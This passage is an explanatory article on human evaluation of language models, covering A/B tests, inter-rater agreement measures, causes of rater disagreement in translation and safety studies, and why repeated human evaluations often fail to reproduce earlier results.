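The factor of 2 is there because both groups' return rates vary by chance. If 10,000 new users enter the test each day, the developer reaches the total of about 75,000 in eight days, then has to wait another week to see whether the last of them return. A product with 500 new users a day would need five months to reach the same total, followed by the same week of waiting, which more traffic can't shorten.

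A/B tests avoid recruiting and training raters, and they measure what users do, such as whether they finish a task or come back. But behaviour can be a poor guide to quality. A user who reads that hard-boiled eggs keep for a month may be satisfied and return the next day, while a rater with a food safety source would mark the answer wrong. A/B tests also show little about why one version did better, and they only work for changes the developer is willing to give to real users.

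Some companies therefore combine the two methods. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) describes online experiments in which the company also measured how relevant each group's search results were. Although the experiments ran on live traffic, human labels were so scarce and expensive that these measurements could detect only large changes. Pinterest therefore used language models to produce more labels.

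## Why raters disagree with each other

Raters who judge the same output often reach different verdicts. Even the professionals in GDPval, who judged work from their own occupations, agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Some disagreements come from mistakes, which better instructions or more raters can reduce. Others arise because careful, well-trained people want different things from an answer.

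### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is a percentage. Suppose Ana and Ben label 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe.

| | Ben: safe | Ben: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Ana: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers, so raw agreement is 90%. But each of them called 90 answers safe, so they would often have agreed even if they had handed out their labels at random. In that case, both would say "safe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would say "unsafe" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa shows how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

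κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Raw agreement is misleading when harm is rare, because most of the answers being counted are safe. If Ben stopped reading and marked everything safe, he would still agree with Ana on 90 answers, but chance agreement would also be 90%, so kappa would drop to 0. Even when Ben reads the answers, he and Ana often disagree on the ones a safety team cares about most. Of the 15 answers that at least one of them flagged as unsafe, both flagged only five.

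Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If Ana and Ben had agreed on "safe" for 45 answers and "unsafe" for another 45, the same 90% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. A kappa of 0.44 on a set with few harmful answers therefore doesn't prove that the raters were careless. Readers can judge this much better if researchers publish the full table of verdicts.

On a numeric scale, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Badawi and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.65 to 0.67 for their mental-health reviewers. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that can handle more than two raters. For pairwise comparisons without ties, chance agreement is usually about 50%, so 75% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.5.

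### Slips and fatigue

Raters misread sentences, lose concentration and press the wrong button, so even the same person can rate the same item differently the second time. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item when they rated it again after a short interval. People are more consistent about very good and very bad items than about middling ones, so this inconsistency matters most when outputs are close in quality.

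In a trial reported in *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score some translations twice. Under the standard method, a translator's two scores for the same text differed by an average of 5.9 points out of 100, while scores from two different translators differed by 15.9. Translators' own inconsistency therefore seems to explain some, but not most, of their disagreement with each other. However, they may have remembered their earlier scores, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

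Using more raters reduces the effect of slips, because different people usually slip on different outputs. If each rater mislabels 10% of answers at random, a majority of three raters is wrong on 2.8% of answers, and a majority of five is wrong on 0.9%. Fatigue weakens this benefit if every rater reaches the same outputs last. Researchers can avoid that by shuffling the order separately for each rater. Tired raters need shorter sessions, since training does little to help them.

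### Unclear guidelines

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products they should never mix, and the chatbot replies that bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas. If the guidelines only say to flag "dangerous information", one careful rater may flag the reply because somebody could misuse it, and another may pass it because it prevents accidents. Hiring 20 more raters would show how many people read the rule each way, but not which reading the researchers intended. The researchers need to clarify the guidelines. Elangovan and colleagues point out that a low kappa in a pilot can alert them to such gaps.

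Zouhar and colleagues measured the effect of better instructions on disagreement between raters. They wrote clearer guidelines, added an interactive tutorial, and replaced a free choice of score from 0 to 100 with steps of five points and a description of each range. A score of 45 to 60, for example, meant that a translation was usable only after substantial revision. The average difference between two translators' scores fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, a real improvement for little effort, but most of the disagreement remained.

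Detailed rating instructions can cause disagreement when their categories overlap. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, criticise Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used scheme for classifying translation errors. Its full version has about 200 subcategories, and some of them overlap, such as "Date format" and "Date/time", so two raters who spot the same wrong date can record different errors. Raters also disagree about where the errors are. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the words that different people marked as wrong overlapped with an F1 score of at most 0.51, where 1 would mean identical markings.

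### Unequal expertise

A translated contract may read well to a rater who doesn't notice that the translation has reversed who owes the money. Raters who lack the relevant knowledge tend to miss the same errors, so adding more such raters only makes the wrong verdict look more certain.

The classic evidence comes from WMT, a machine translation conference that has used people to rate competing systems since 2006. In 2020, crowd workers rated the Chinese-to-English translations by comparing them with a human translation. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had new raters judge many of the same translations against the Chinese original. Crowd workers and professional translators scored them on the same 0-to-6 scale. A separate group of professionals used a version of MQM, in which they marked each error and usually gave five penalty points for a major error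 and one point for a minor error. The table shows where five of the ten translations ranked.

| Translation | WMT crowd | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | Not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

WMT's crowd workers ranked a professional human translation last of the nine versions they rated. Both groups of professionals ranked it second, behind the other human translation. The professional groups ranked all five versions identically, although they were different people using different methods. The two crowds disagreed with the professionals and with each other. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Freitag and colleagues collected three professional ratings per passage and only one from the crowd. But noise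 alone can't easily explain why the WMT crowd's ranking ran in the opposite direction to that of the professionals who marked errors.

Professionals differ too, mostly in how harsh they are. Among the six who marked errors in the Chinese-to-English translations, the most lenient gave 3.5 penalty points per passage and the harshest gave 6.3, while the best and worst machine systems were 0.8 points apart. These differences did not overturn the ranking of systems because each professional scored all ten versions of a document, so a harsh rater penalised every system. This is a simple remedy when raters differ in strictness, and it doesn't require them to change their standards.

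### What later translation campaigns changed

WMT has since moved towards professional raters who mark errors. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler method called error span annotation. Raters highlight each error and label it major or minor, without choosing a category, then score the passage from 0 to 100. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues used this method for all but two of the language pairs that humans evaluated. For those two, raters used the more detailed MQM.

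For its latest round, WMT (2026) planned to show raters several translations of the same text together. The trial by Zouhar and colleagues suggests that this makes rating faster and more consistent. When translators saw three versions at once instead of one, the time per passage fell from 78 seconds to 54, and the average difference between two translators' scores fell from 20 points to 17. WMT also decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking like the misleading one from 2025.

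Even professional raters need time to judge carefully. Popov and colleagues had 13 professional translators re-rate English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 campaign without time pressure, then compared their ratings with those of the original WMT raters and of in-house raters who had good English but weren't required to have a translation degree.

| Raters | Median time per passage | Errors found per passage |
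|---|---|---|
| WMT 2024 | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house raters | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The in-house raters used nearly the same instructions as WMT's raters but found five times as many errors, so the choice of raters and the time they took seem to matter more than the instructions. However, the study can't separate the effects of skill and time, because the better-trained raters also worked more slowly.

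The extra care changed the result. With the 0 to 100 scores, the professionals' verdicts sorted the eight translations into seven statistically distinct groups, while WMT's verdicts on the same passages produced only two. The human translation moved from third place to first. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, which had a system in the comparison, but it came fifth in both rankings. Their method is expensive because each verdict took about 11 times as long.

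### Agreement is not accuracy

Raters on a panel can agree well with each other and still produce scores that are useless for the question being studied. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) re-examined SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries that Fabbri and colleagues released in 2021. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored each summary for qualities such as coherence and relevance. The two panels' average scores were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07.

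Each crowd worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers were clearly responding to something they all saw rather than guessing. But their scores varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that had summarised it, so they were almost useless for finding the best system.

Measuring inter-rater agreement would not have revealed this. The crowd's Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, while the experts' was 0.41 in their first round, so a team that chose its panel by agreement would have picked the crowd. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in a second round, when they could see each other's earlier scores. Some of them may have corrected mistakes and others may have moved towards their colleagues' scores, but the agreement figure doesn't separate the two.

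### Different values

Two raters can know the subject, understand the guidelines, read carefully and still disagree. Suppose a user asks how to fast for three days, and the chatbot explains the risks and then gives instructions. One rater may approve because adults can make their own choices, while another objects because some readers will have eating disorders. Training could make them agree only by telling them which concern matters more, and their ratings would then reflect the researchers' values instead of their own. Adding raters wouldn't remove the disagreement, but it would give a better estimate of how many people hold each view, provided the researchers recruited them from the right population.

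Researchers can sometimes reduce disagreement by asking raters to score each quality on its own. Popov and colleagues asked for separate scores for accuracy and fluency, and their results suggest that the best systems may now beat human translators on accuracy while still sounding less natural. With a single overall score, a rater who cares most about accuracy would disagree with one who cares most about fluency, though neither would have made a mistake.

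### TASTE

The different causes of disagreement all appear in a study of AI safety researchers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied whether AI models could judge proposals for safety research, a task with no answer key. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts about research problems, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety.

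Four researchers judged the proposals for each prompt. They first scored each proposal alone, from 1 to 5, and stated whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so a researcher who gave in to a discussion partner wouldn't automatically raise the agreement figure.

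| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement was clearly above chance only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after talking, where it reached 68%. Averaging the two partners' earlier scores produced only 57%, so the conversations may have added something that pooling opinions did not. However, the strong-confidence groups had only about 60 to 75 preferences each, and the rise from 59% before discussion to 68% after could easily be due to chance.

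Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by main cause, so each cause's share is approximate.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
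| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| The proposal was confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal should answer the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, gaps in knowledge and unclear text or instructions account for 37% of the disagreements, and better preparation could prevent many of these. The two largest causes are harder to remove. In one case, a researcher preferred a proposal because it was a simple first step, while her partner found it unoriginal. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings. All ten researchers work in the same small field, so a panel from the general public would probably disagree about values more often.

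To build a test for models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. Most of the resulting 92 pairs combined proposals written for different prompts. Humans agree with the chosen labels an estimated 77% of the time, a kappa of about 0.54.

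That figure is an estimate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion, sometimes two different people, and checked which proposal scored higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. One person supplied about 40% of the labels.

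Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models tested, matched the human label on 60% of pairs. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so this result is only just distinguishable from guessing. Part of the problem was that models rewarded proposals for answering the prompt, even though they were told to ignore this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that combined proposals from different prompts, where this mattered less.

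A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss their judgments and the models could not. One of the researchers replied that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The figures of 60% for Fable 5 and 53% for a researcher working alone are not directly comparable, because the 53% covers all the preferences researchers gave, including many close calls, while the models were tested only on the 92 selected pairs.

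Filtering raised agreement from 53% to 77%, largely by removing the hard cases. Of 353 preferences between proposals for the same prompt, 65 came with strong confidence after discussion, and only 19 of those also had a gap of two points. The finished test therefore measures whether a model can recognise differences that at least one experienced researcher finds obvious. It is less useful to a research manager who has already rejected the weak proposals and needs help with the close ones, because it contains few close cases.

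Agreement also doesn't show that the researchers were right. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scored research judgment by results instead. Models and human experts chose experiments for eight AI research tasks, a separate coding agent ran them, and the score depended on how well the resulting solution worked. Claude Opus 5.5, which Baig and colleagues did not test, needed less than half as much computing time as the best human attempts to reach the same scores, although the margin of error runs from a slight advantage to a fourfold one. The two studies don't contradict each other, because choosing experiments with quick, measurable results is a different skill from judging a proposal on paper. But a score of 60% on TASTE is weak evidence that models have poor research judgment in general.

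### Reporting disagreement or settling it

When raters disagree, researchers often take a majority vote, which hides how close the vote was. If five raters vote 5–0 that one answer is safe and 3–2 that another is, both may be recorded as safe. Narayanan cites Plank (2022) and Nie and colleagues (2020) for the view that disagreement is information and not just noise. In safety work, a 3–2 split may mean that many users would object to the answer. The two dissenters may also be right, for example if they are the only doctors on the panel.

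A developer must eventually either release the model or hold it back, and when raters disagree, that decision can depend on how their verdicts are combined. For Ana and Ben's 100 answers, the failure rate is 5% if an answer counts as unsafe only when both raters flag it, 15% if one flag is enough, and 10% if the developer uses either rater's verdicts alone. A developer with a limit of 8% would release the model under the first rule and hold it back under the others.

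The developer needs a rule, but researchers can still keep the individual verdicts and report all three rates. The right rule depends on which mistake would be worse. For advice about toxic chemicals, one credible objection may be enough to count an answer as unsafe, while for a mildly rude joke, requiring a majority seems more sensible. The developer can choose the rule before seeing the rates, so that it can't pick whichever one lets the model pass.

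Reporting disagreement is only useful if researchers have first dealt with disagreement caused by avoidable mistakes. A 3–2 split caused by a rater misreading the answer is not evidence of what users would think. A discussion stage like the one in TASTE can catch such errors, but researchers then need to report the disagreements that remain instead of filtering them out.

Reporting disagreement also costs money, because several people have to judge the same output. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 102,060 judged items in WMT's 2026 human evaluation, but only about a fifth of the translated passages had more than one set of markings. A safety team could compromise by collecting one verdict on most answers and adding more verdicts for every answer the first rater flags and for a random sample of the rest. The random sample can catch problems the first rater misses. If Ana had worked alone, nobody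 would have looked again at the five answers that only Ben flagged.

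## Why a repeated study can give a different result

A team that repeats a human evaluation usually hires different raters, who may disagree with the original raters for the same reasons that raters within a study disagree with each other. The model, the pay and the details of the procedure can change too. Often the new team can't find out exactly what the original team did.

In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) distinguish repeatable experiments from reproducible results. An experiment is repeatable if someone can run it again with an identical design, and its result is reproducible if doing so produces the same result. Suppose a team compares two chatbots on questions about food safety. If the team loses the replies that its raters saw, the experiment isn't repeatable. If the team keeps everything and runs the experiment again,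 but a new panel prefers the other chatbot, the experiment is repeatable but the result isn't reproducible. This can happen even when agreement within the first panel was high.

### Few studies can be run again

In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues looked for past human evaluations that several labs could repeat. They searched papers from 2018 to 2022 in ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, and its sister journal TACL. They kept papers that contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants", then narrowed the list further.

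| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Matched the search | 177 |
| Reported a new human evaluation that other labs could afford to repeat | 116 |
| Authors replied to emails | 45 |
| Authors supplied enough detail to continue | 20 |
| Researchers recovered every detail they needed | 15 |

Of the 116 papers, 15 (13%) remained at the end. Cost and difficulty explain little of this loss, because the researchers had already excluded studies that would cost more than about $2,000 in payments to raters, followed people over time, or needed specialists such as doctors. These limits removed only a few papers, and most of the others excluded at that stage had no new human evaluation to repeat.

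The main barrier was missing information. Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers could be repeated from public information alone. When authors replied but couldn't help, it was most often because they had left the position they held during the study, usually as graduate students, and nobody had kept the files. Some company researchers couldn't share details for business reasons.

To check the 5% figure, Belz and colleagues drew 20 papers at random from a larger set and found enough public information for one of them. This result agrees with the larger sample, but it is weak support because one in 20 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from almost 0% to about 25%. The 20 papers reported 26 experiments, and the total number of raters was clear in only 14.

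The $2,000 limit also means that the search says little about expensive expert studies, such as those with hundreds of one-hour comparisons.

Once they had the details of the six experiments they had selected to repeat, Belz and colleagues found flaws in five of them. Some scores were misreported, which made systems look better or worse than they were, and some outputs stayed in a fixed order because the shuffling had failed. In one case, the original researchers applied improvised attention checks to only some raters, then kept the work that failing raters had already done. In another, they used a preferred rater's verdicts instead of averaging. Readers would have been unlikely to spot most of these flaws from the papers.

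A lab that repeats a flawed experiment must either copy its flaws or correct them and so run a different experiment. Belz and colleagues therefore changed their plan and decided to standardise the studies, correct them where necessary, and have two labs run each one, so that they could compare the new runs with each other.

### What papers report now

Newer papers still leave out much of what another team would need. In an audit published in June 2026, Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in full and checked each for 20 details, including the guidelines, the raters' pay and the number of outputs. They would expect most studies to report 15 or 16 details, but the median paper reported 7. About half described the guidelines, 29% gave payment information, and 9% reported any measure of statistical confidence. They counted any mention of a detail, however vague, so the share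 of papers that another team could follow is probably lower.

Most of these results also rest on little evidence, since the typical panel had only three raters and no paper used a power analysis.

Human evaluation is also becoming less common in research on long-form generation, such as dialogue, summaries and stories. Counts from Mei and colleagues imply that 61% of such papers used it in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The number of papers with a human evaluation still rose, from 446 to 872, because the total number of papers on long-form generation grew faster. These counts are approximate because language models sorted the papers. When people checked 356 of the papers that the models had selected, 72 didn't belong.

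### How often results come out the same

Since 2021, researchers have organised shared tasks in which teams volunteer to repeat published evaluations. The first round received four repeats (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021, *The ReproGen Shared Task on Reproducibility of Human Evaluations in NLG*) and the second received five (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2022, *The 2022 Reprogen Shared Task On Reproducibility Of Evaluations In NLG*). Reproducibility varied widely in both. Belz and colleagues reviewed these rounds and an earlier exercise, and found no repeat that ranked the systems in the same order as the original study on every quality it measured.

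The series continued under the name ReproNLP. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, describe the latest round as probably the last. They measure how far scores moved with CV*, a version of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) that corrects for small samples. The approach comes from metrology, the science of measurement, whose definitions *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) adapts to language technology. For two studies, CV* is almost exactly the difference between their scores as a percentage of the average score:

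CV* ≈ 100 × |score 1 − score 2| / average of the two scores

CV* is calculated after shifting the scale to start at 0, so scores of 4.71 and 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 5 become 3.71 and 2.85. Their difference is 0.86 and their average is 3.28, which gives a CV* of about 26. Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10 good, from 10 to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor.

Those two scores come from an experiment by Yao and colleagues (2022), in which raters scored the readability of questions and answers about children's stories. Two teams have repeated the experiment. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) gives the results of the earlier repeat.

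| Source of the questions and answers | Original | 2024 repeat | 2025 repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.95 | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| Yao and colleagues' system | 4.71 | 4.52 | 3.85 |
| Older system | 4.08 | 4.17 | 3.14 |

The 2024 scores were close to the original ones, with an average CV* of 4.8, while the 2025 scores were much lower, with an average CV* of 25.9. All three studies ranked the systems in the same order, so a developer who wanted to know which system was better would have got the right answer from any of them. But a developer who required a score of at least 4 would have accepted the new system twice and rejected it once.

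A repeat of an experiment by Reif and colleagues (2022) matched the original much less closely, although its average CV* was similar, at 29.9. Raters scored how well rewritten sentences kept their original meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100. A paraphrasing system came first of six in the original study, with a score of 90, and last in the repeat, with 46. Only 6 of the 15 pairs of systems were in the same order in both studies. Some changes in rank were likely because five of the original scores lay within about five points of each other, but that can't explain the paraphrasing system's fall of 44 points.

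In an experiment by August and colleagues (2022), two raters checked scientific definitions for factual errors. They agreed that 16% of one system's definitions contained errors, far fewer than the 33% and 67% for the other two systems. In the repeat, also with two raters, the figures were nearly the same for all three systems, at 57%, 51% and 54%.

Partner labs in the project behind these repeats reported 14 of them in the 2024 round and eight in 2025. In 11 of the 22, every pair of systems that the original study had compared kept its order. A random ordering of three systems would match the original only one time in six, so this is better than chance, but it is still a poor record for the method that researchers use to check all other evaluation methods.

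Two repeats of the same experiment can also contradict each other. Feng and colleagues (2021) had four raters judge how informative meeting summaries were. Two labs each repeated the experiment with four raters. One lab's scores for the seven systems correlated with the original scores at 0.99, and the other's at 0.01. Anyone who saw only one repeat would have confidently concluded that the original result was reproducible or that it wasn't, depending on the lab.

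Results can differ even when the ratings are the same. For an experiment by Atanasova and colleagues (2020), two labs recalculated the published scores from the original raters' verdicts. Neither lab got the published numbers, and their results also differed from each other.

Studies with more raters and simpler questions tend to reproduce better. In an experiment by Hosking and Lapata (2021), raters chose which of two texts was closer in meaning to a third. Two labs repeated it with 120 raters each, and all six pairs of systems kept their order both times. Tasks that required raters to count reproduced worst. In one such experiment, raters found no repetitions in a system's texts the first time and 13 the second. Across the rounds from 2023 to 2025, CV* averaged 16 for relative judgments and 23 for direct ratings. However, these patterns come from only 26 experiments, and the formats use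 different scales, which alone affects CV*.

### Why scoring more outputs isn't enough

Suppose m raters each score the same n outputs from one system. The variance of the average score, which is the square of its standard error, is:

Variance = (rater variance / m) + (output variance / n) + (residual variance / (m × n))

Rater variance comes from differences in strictness between raters, and output variance comes from differences in quality between outputs. Residual variance covers everything else, such as scoring mistakes and one person's reaction to a particular output. Scoring more outputs reduces the effect of output and residual variance on the result, but only adding raters reduces the effect of rater variance.

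The table shows the standard error on a five-point scale, assuming standard deviations of 0.3 points for strictness, 0.8 for output quality and 0.7 for the residual.

| Outputs | 3 raters | 10 raters | 30 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 170 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

With three raters, the standard error never falls below 0.3/√3, or about 0.17, no matter how many outputs they score. If another team repeats the study with three new raters, the two averages will differ by more than 0.24 points about a third of the time, and by more than 0.48 about one time in twenty.

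The fall in the readability scores is too large to be explained by this much variation between raters. Both the original study and the 2025 repeat used five raters, so a spread of 0.3 would typically produce a difference of about 0.19 points. The new system's score fell by 0.86. Either the raters varied much more than in this example, or something else changed.

Researchers can easily miss the problem, because a simple margin of error treats every verdict as independent. Three raters who score 10,000 outputs produce 30,000 verdicts, and the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.006 instead of 0.17. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used real ratings of toxic comments to simulate studies comparing a good model with a deliberately worsened one. In the original data, the same people rated whole batches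 of 20 comments. When the simulation kept these batches together, a study needed two to five times as many ratings to detect the difference. Researchers who ignore such batches will declare some differences significant too early.

A study can also have too few outputs, and even a thousand raters can't make up for having only ten. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, which covers studies where people respond to a sample of items, shows that adding participants can't raise a study's power above a limit set by the sample of items.

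### What cancels when raters judge two systems

When the same raters judge two systems, differences in the raters' general strictness cancel out, as they did when professional translators each scored every version of a document. A ranking can therefore stay the same even when every score falls, as it did for the questions about children's stories.

Raters' preferences for one system over another don't cancel out when the systems' scores are compared. If one rater likes short answers and another likes detailed ones, they will see different gaps between a concise system and a thorough one. Suppose this gap varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With three raters, the standard error of the comparison is then at least 0.2/√3, or about 0.12 points. If the better system's true lead is 0.1 points, about one three-rater panel in five will rank the worse system higher, even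 if it judges unlimited outputs.

The paraphrasing system fell from first place to last. Its score dropped by 44 points while the score for human-written text dropped by only 10, so a difference in strictness between the panels can't explain the fall. The panels may have had different standards for what counts as keeping the meaning, or the studies may have differed in some way that nobody recorded.

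*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) measured how much more repeatable a study becomes when one rater scores every system's version of the same text. The researchers collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, drew many simulated studies from them, and calculated how often a repeat agreed with the direction of every significant difference in the original. For English-to-German translations, giving all versions of a text to the same rater made this agreement roughly twice as likely as assigning them freely. But every simulated study drew on the same seven translators, so a repeat with a new panel could agree less often than these results suggest.

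Riley and colleagues' results also support the earlier advice to spend a fixed budget on more texts instead of second ratings, but the best split depends on the study's goal. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, argue that studies often need more than 10 raters per output. They studied subjective questions, such as whether a comment is toxic, and found that more raters per output helped capture the range of opinion, while more outputs helped more when only the majority verdict mattered. For the range of opinion, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found in *Forest vs Tree* that 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough on at least one measure for every dataset they tested, almost always with more than 10 raters per output.

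A study can also use more raters without having more people judge each output. Three people who each score the same 170 outputs produce 510 verdicts and, in the example above, a standard error of 0.19. If 30 people each score 17 different outputs, the team pays for the same number of verdicts, but the standard error falls to 0.07. The team has to train 27 more people, and it can no longer measure inter-rater agreement unless some outputs overlap. Using more raters is often worthwhile for short answers with simple guidelines, but training and recruitment may cost too much for legal or medical work.

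### What changes between runs

The most obvious change is in the raters. Crowd workers leave a platform, vendors replace their staff, and students graduate. Even careful repeats may pay raters differently. The partner labs in ReproNLP set pay using a common procedure for calculating fair rates instead of copying the original rates. Belz and Thomson point out that recorded features of the design can't explain why two repeats of the same experiment disagree, because both labs followed the same design. They suggest the choice of raters and the quality of the work as possible causes. In *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) add the choice of outputs as another possible cause.

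**Raters' standards.** People who use good chatbots every day may expect more from a text than people did in 2020. The 2024 and 2025 rounds of ReproNLP contain a hint of this. Eight of the repeats used quality scales with at least four points, and 41 of their 44 comparable average scores were lower than the originals. The original papers appeared between 2018 and 2022, mostly before chatbots became popular.

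Rising standards are only one possible explanation for the lower scores. The original studies may have used friendlier raters, such as colleagues and students, and the 44 scores come from only five original papers. Scores for human-written text also fell, which suggests that raters became stricter in general, not just less patient with clumsy machine writing.

A repeated study may not be able to use the same model, because developers withdraw old models and update others under the same name. A team can still repeat the judging if someone saved the original outputs, but it can't test the old model on new questions. Of the 45 papers whose authors replied to Belz and colleagues, 16 dropped out because the authors couldn't supply the outputs or the interface that raters had used. Even when the model is still available, new outputs aren't an exact substitute, because most chatbots word their answers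 differently each time.

**Raters' own use of AI.** In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model to do it. In a follow-up on another platform, the estimate was about 30%, and it fell by roughly half when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and made copying text harder. These figures are old and come from a writing task. Raters have less reason to use AI for choosing the better of two short answers, which takes little effort, than for reading a long report and explaining their verdict in writing.

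Attention checks may no longer catch raters who use chatbots to answer. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered online surveys and passed nearly all the standard checks. His experiment shows that such cheating is possible, but not how common it is among raters. If several raters consult the same chatbot, their verdicts will probably agree more, and a researcher who relies on kappa would mistake the higher agreement for better ratings. The results could then change whenever the raters switched to a newer chatbot.

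### Why scores from separate studies don't share a scale

All three studies that compared the older and newer systems directly found that the newer one was better. Comparing the older system's score of 4.08 in the original readability study with the newer system's 3.85 in the 2025 repeat would suggest the opposite.

The averages from two studies may not be comparable even when both use a scale from 1 to 5. A 4 from a strict panel means something different from a 4 from a lenient one, and each study may also use different outputs and wording. Studies can even use the same name for different qualities. Belz and Thomson note that the question about "readability" in this experiment also mentioned grammar and clarity, so another study of readability might ask about something narrower.

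Statistical adjustment solves only part of the problem. Riley and colleagues tentatively recommend converting each rater's scores so that all raters have the same average and spread. This works within a study if every rater sees a similar mix of outputs, but it would hide real progress between studies. If one study tested five weak systems and another tested five strong ones, both groups would have the same average after the conversion.

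Win rates have a similar weakness because they depend on the opponent. A system that wins 70% of its comparisons with a poor chatbot may be worse than a system that wins 45% against an excellent chatbot.

Including the same older system in every study gives readers a reference point. The newer system's lead over the older one was 0.63 points in the original study, 0.35 in the 2024 repeat and 0.71 in the 2025 repeat. These leads are more consistent than the scores, but the largest is still about twice the smallest. The safest way to find out which of two systems is better is to have the same raters judge both in a single study.

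### What datasheets can and cannot fix

Most attempts to repeat old studies failed because details of the original design were missing. Evaluation datasheets such as HEDS address this by having researchers record who the raters were, what training they had, how many outputs each one judged and what question they answered. Filling in the form takes far less effort than reconstructing the details from old emails after a student has left. Mei and colleagues show that a single paragraph can hold most of the essentials.

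A completed form may still be too vague to follow. Belz and colleagues found that researchers could think their descriptions were complete when they could be read in several ways. They suggest having an outsider fill in the form from the paper and note where they get stuck. Mei and colleagues add that peer reviewers rarely check such checklists for accuracy. A datasheet also wouldn't reveal a failed shuffle or a miscopied score, since the researchers would record what they meant to do.

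Researchers can make such errors easier to find by publishing the outputs, the interface and every individual verdict. If they also include an anonymous code for each rater, others can estimate how much the result depends on who was on the panel. Pandita and colleagues say that public datasets often lack these codes, which limited their study to three datasets.

Even when a study is fully documented, the original raters may be unavailable and their replacements may have different tastes. A team can test for this effect by splitting a large panel into two random halves and checking whether both produce the same ranking. This costs almost nothing, but it can't detect problems that both halves share, such as unclear guidelines or widespread chatbot use among raters. Having each new panel score some outputs from an earlier study can reveal whether standards have shifted.

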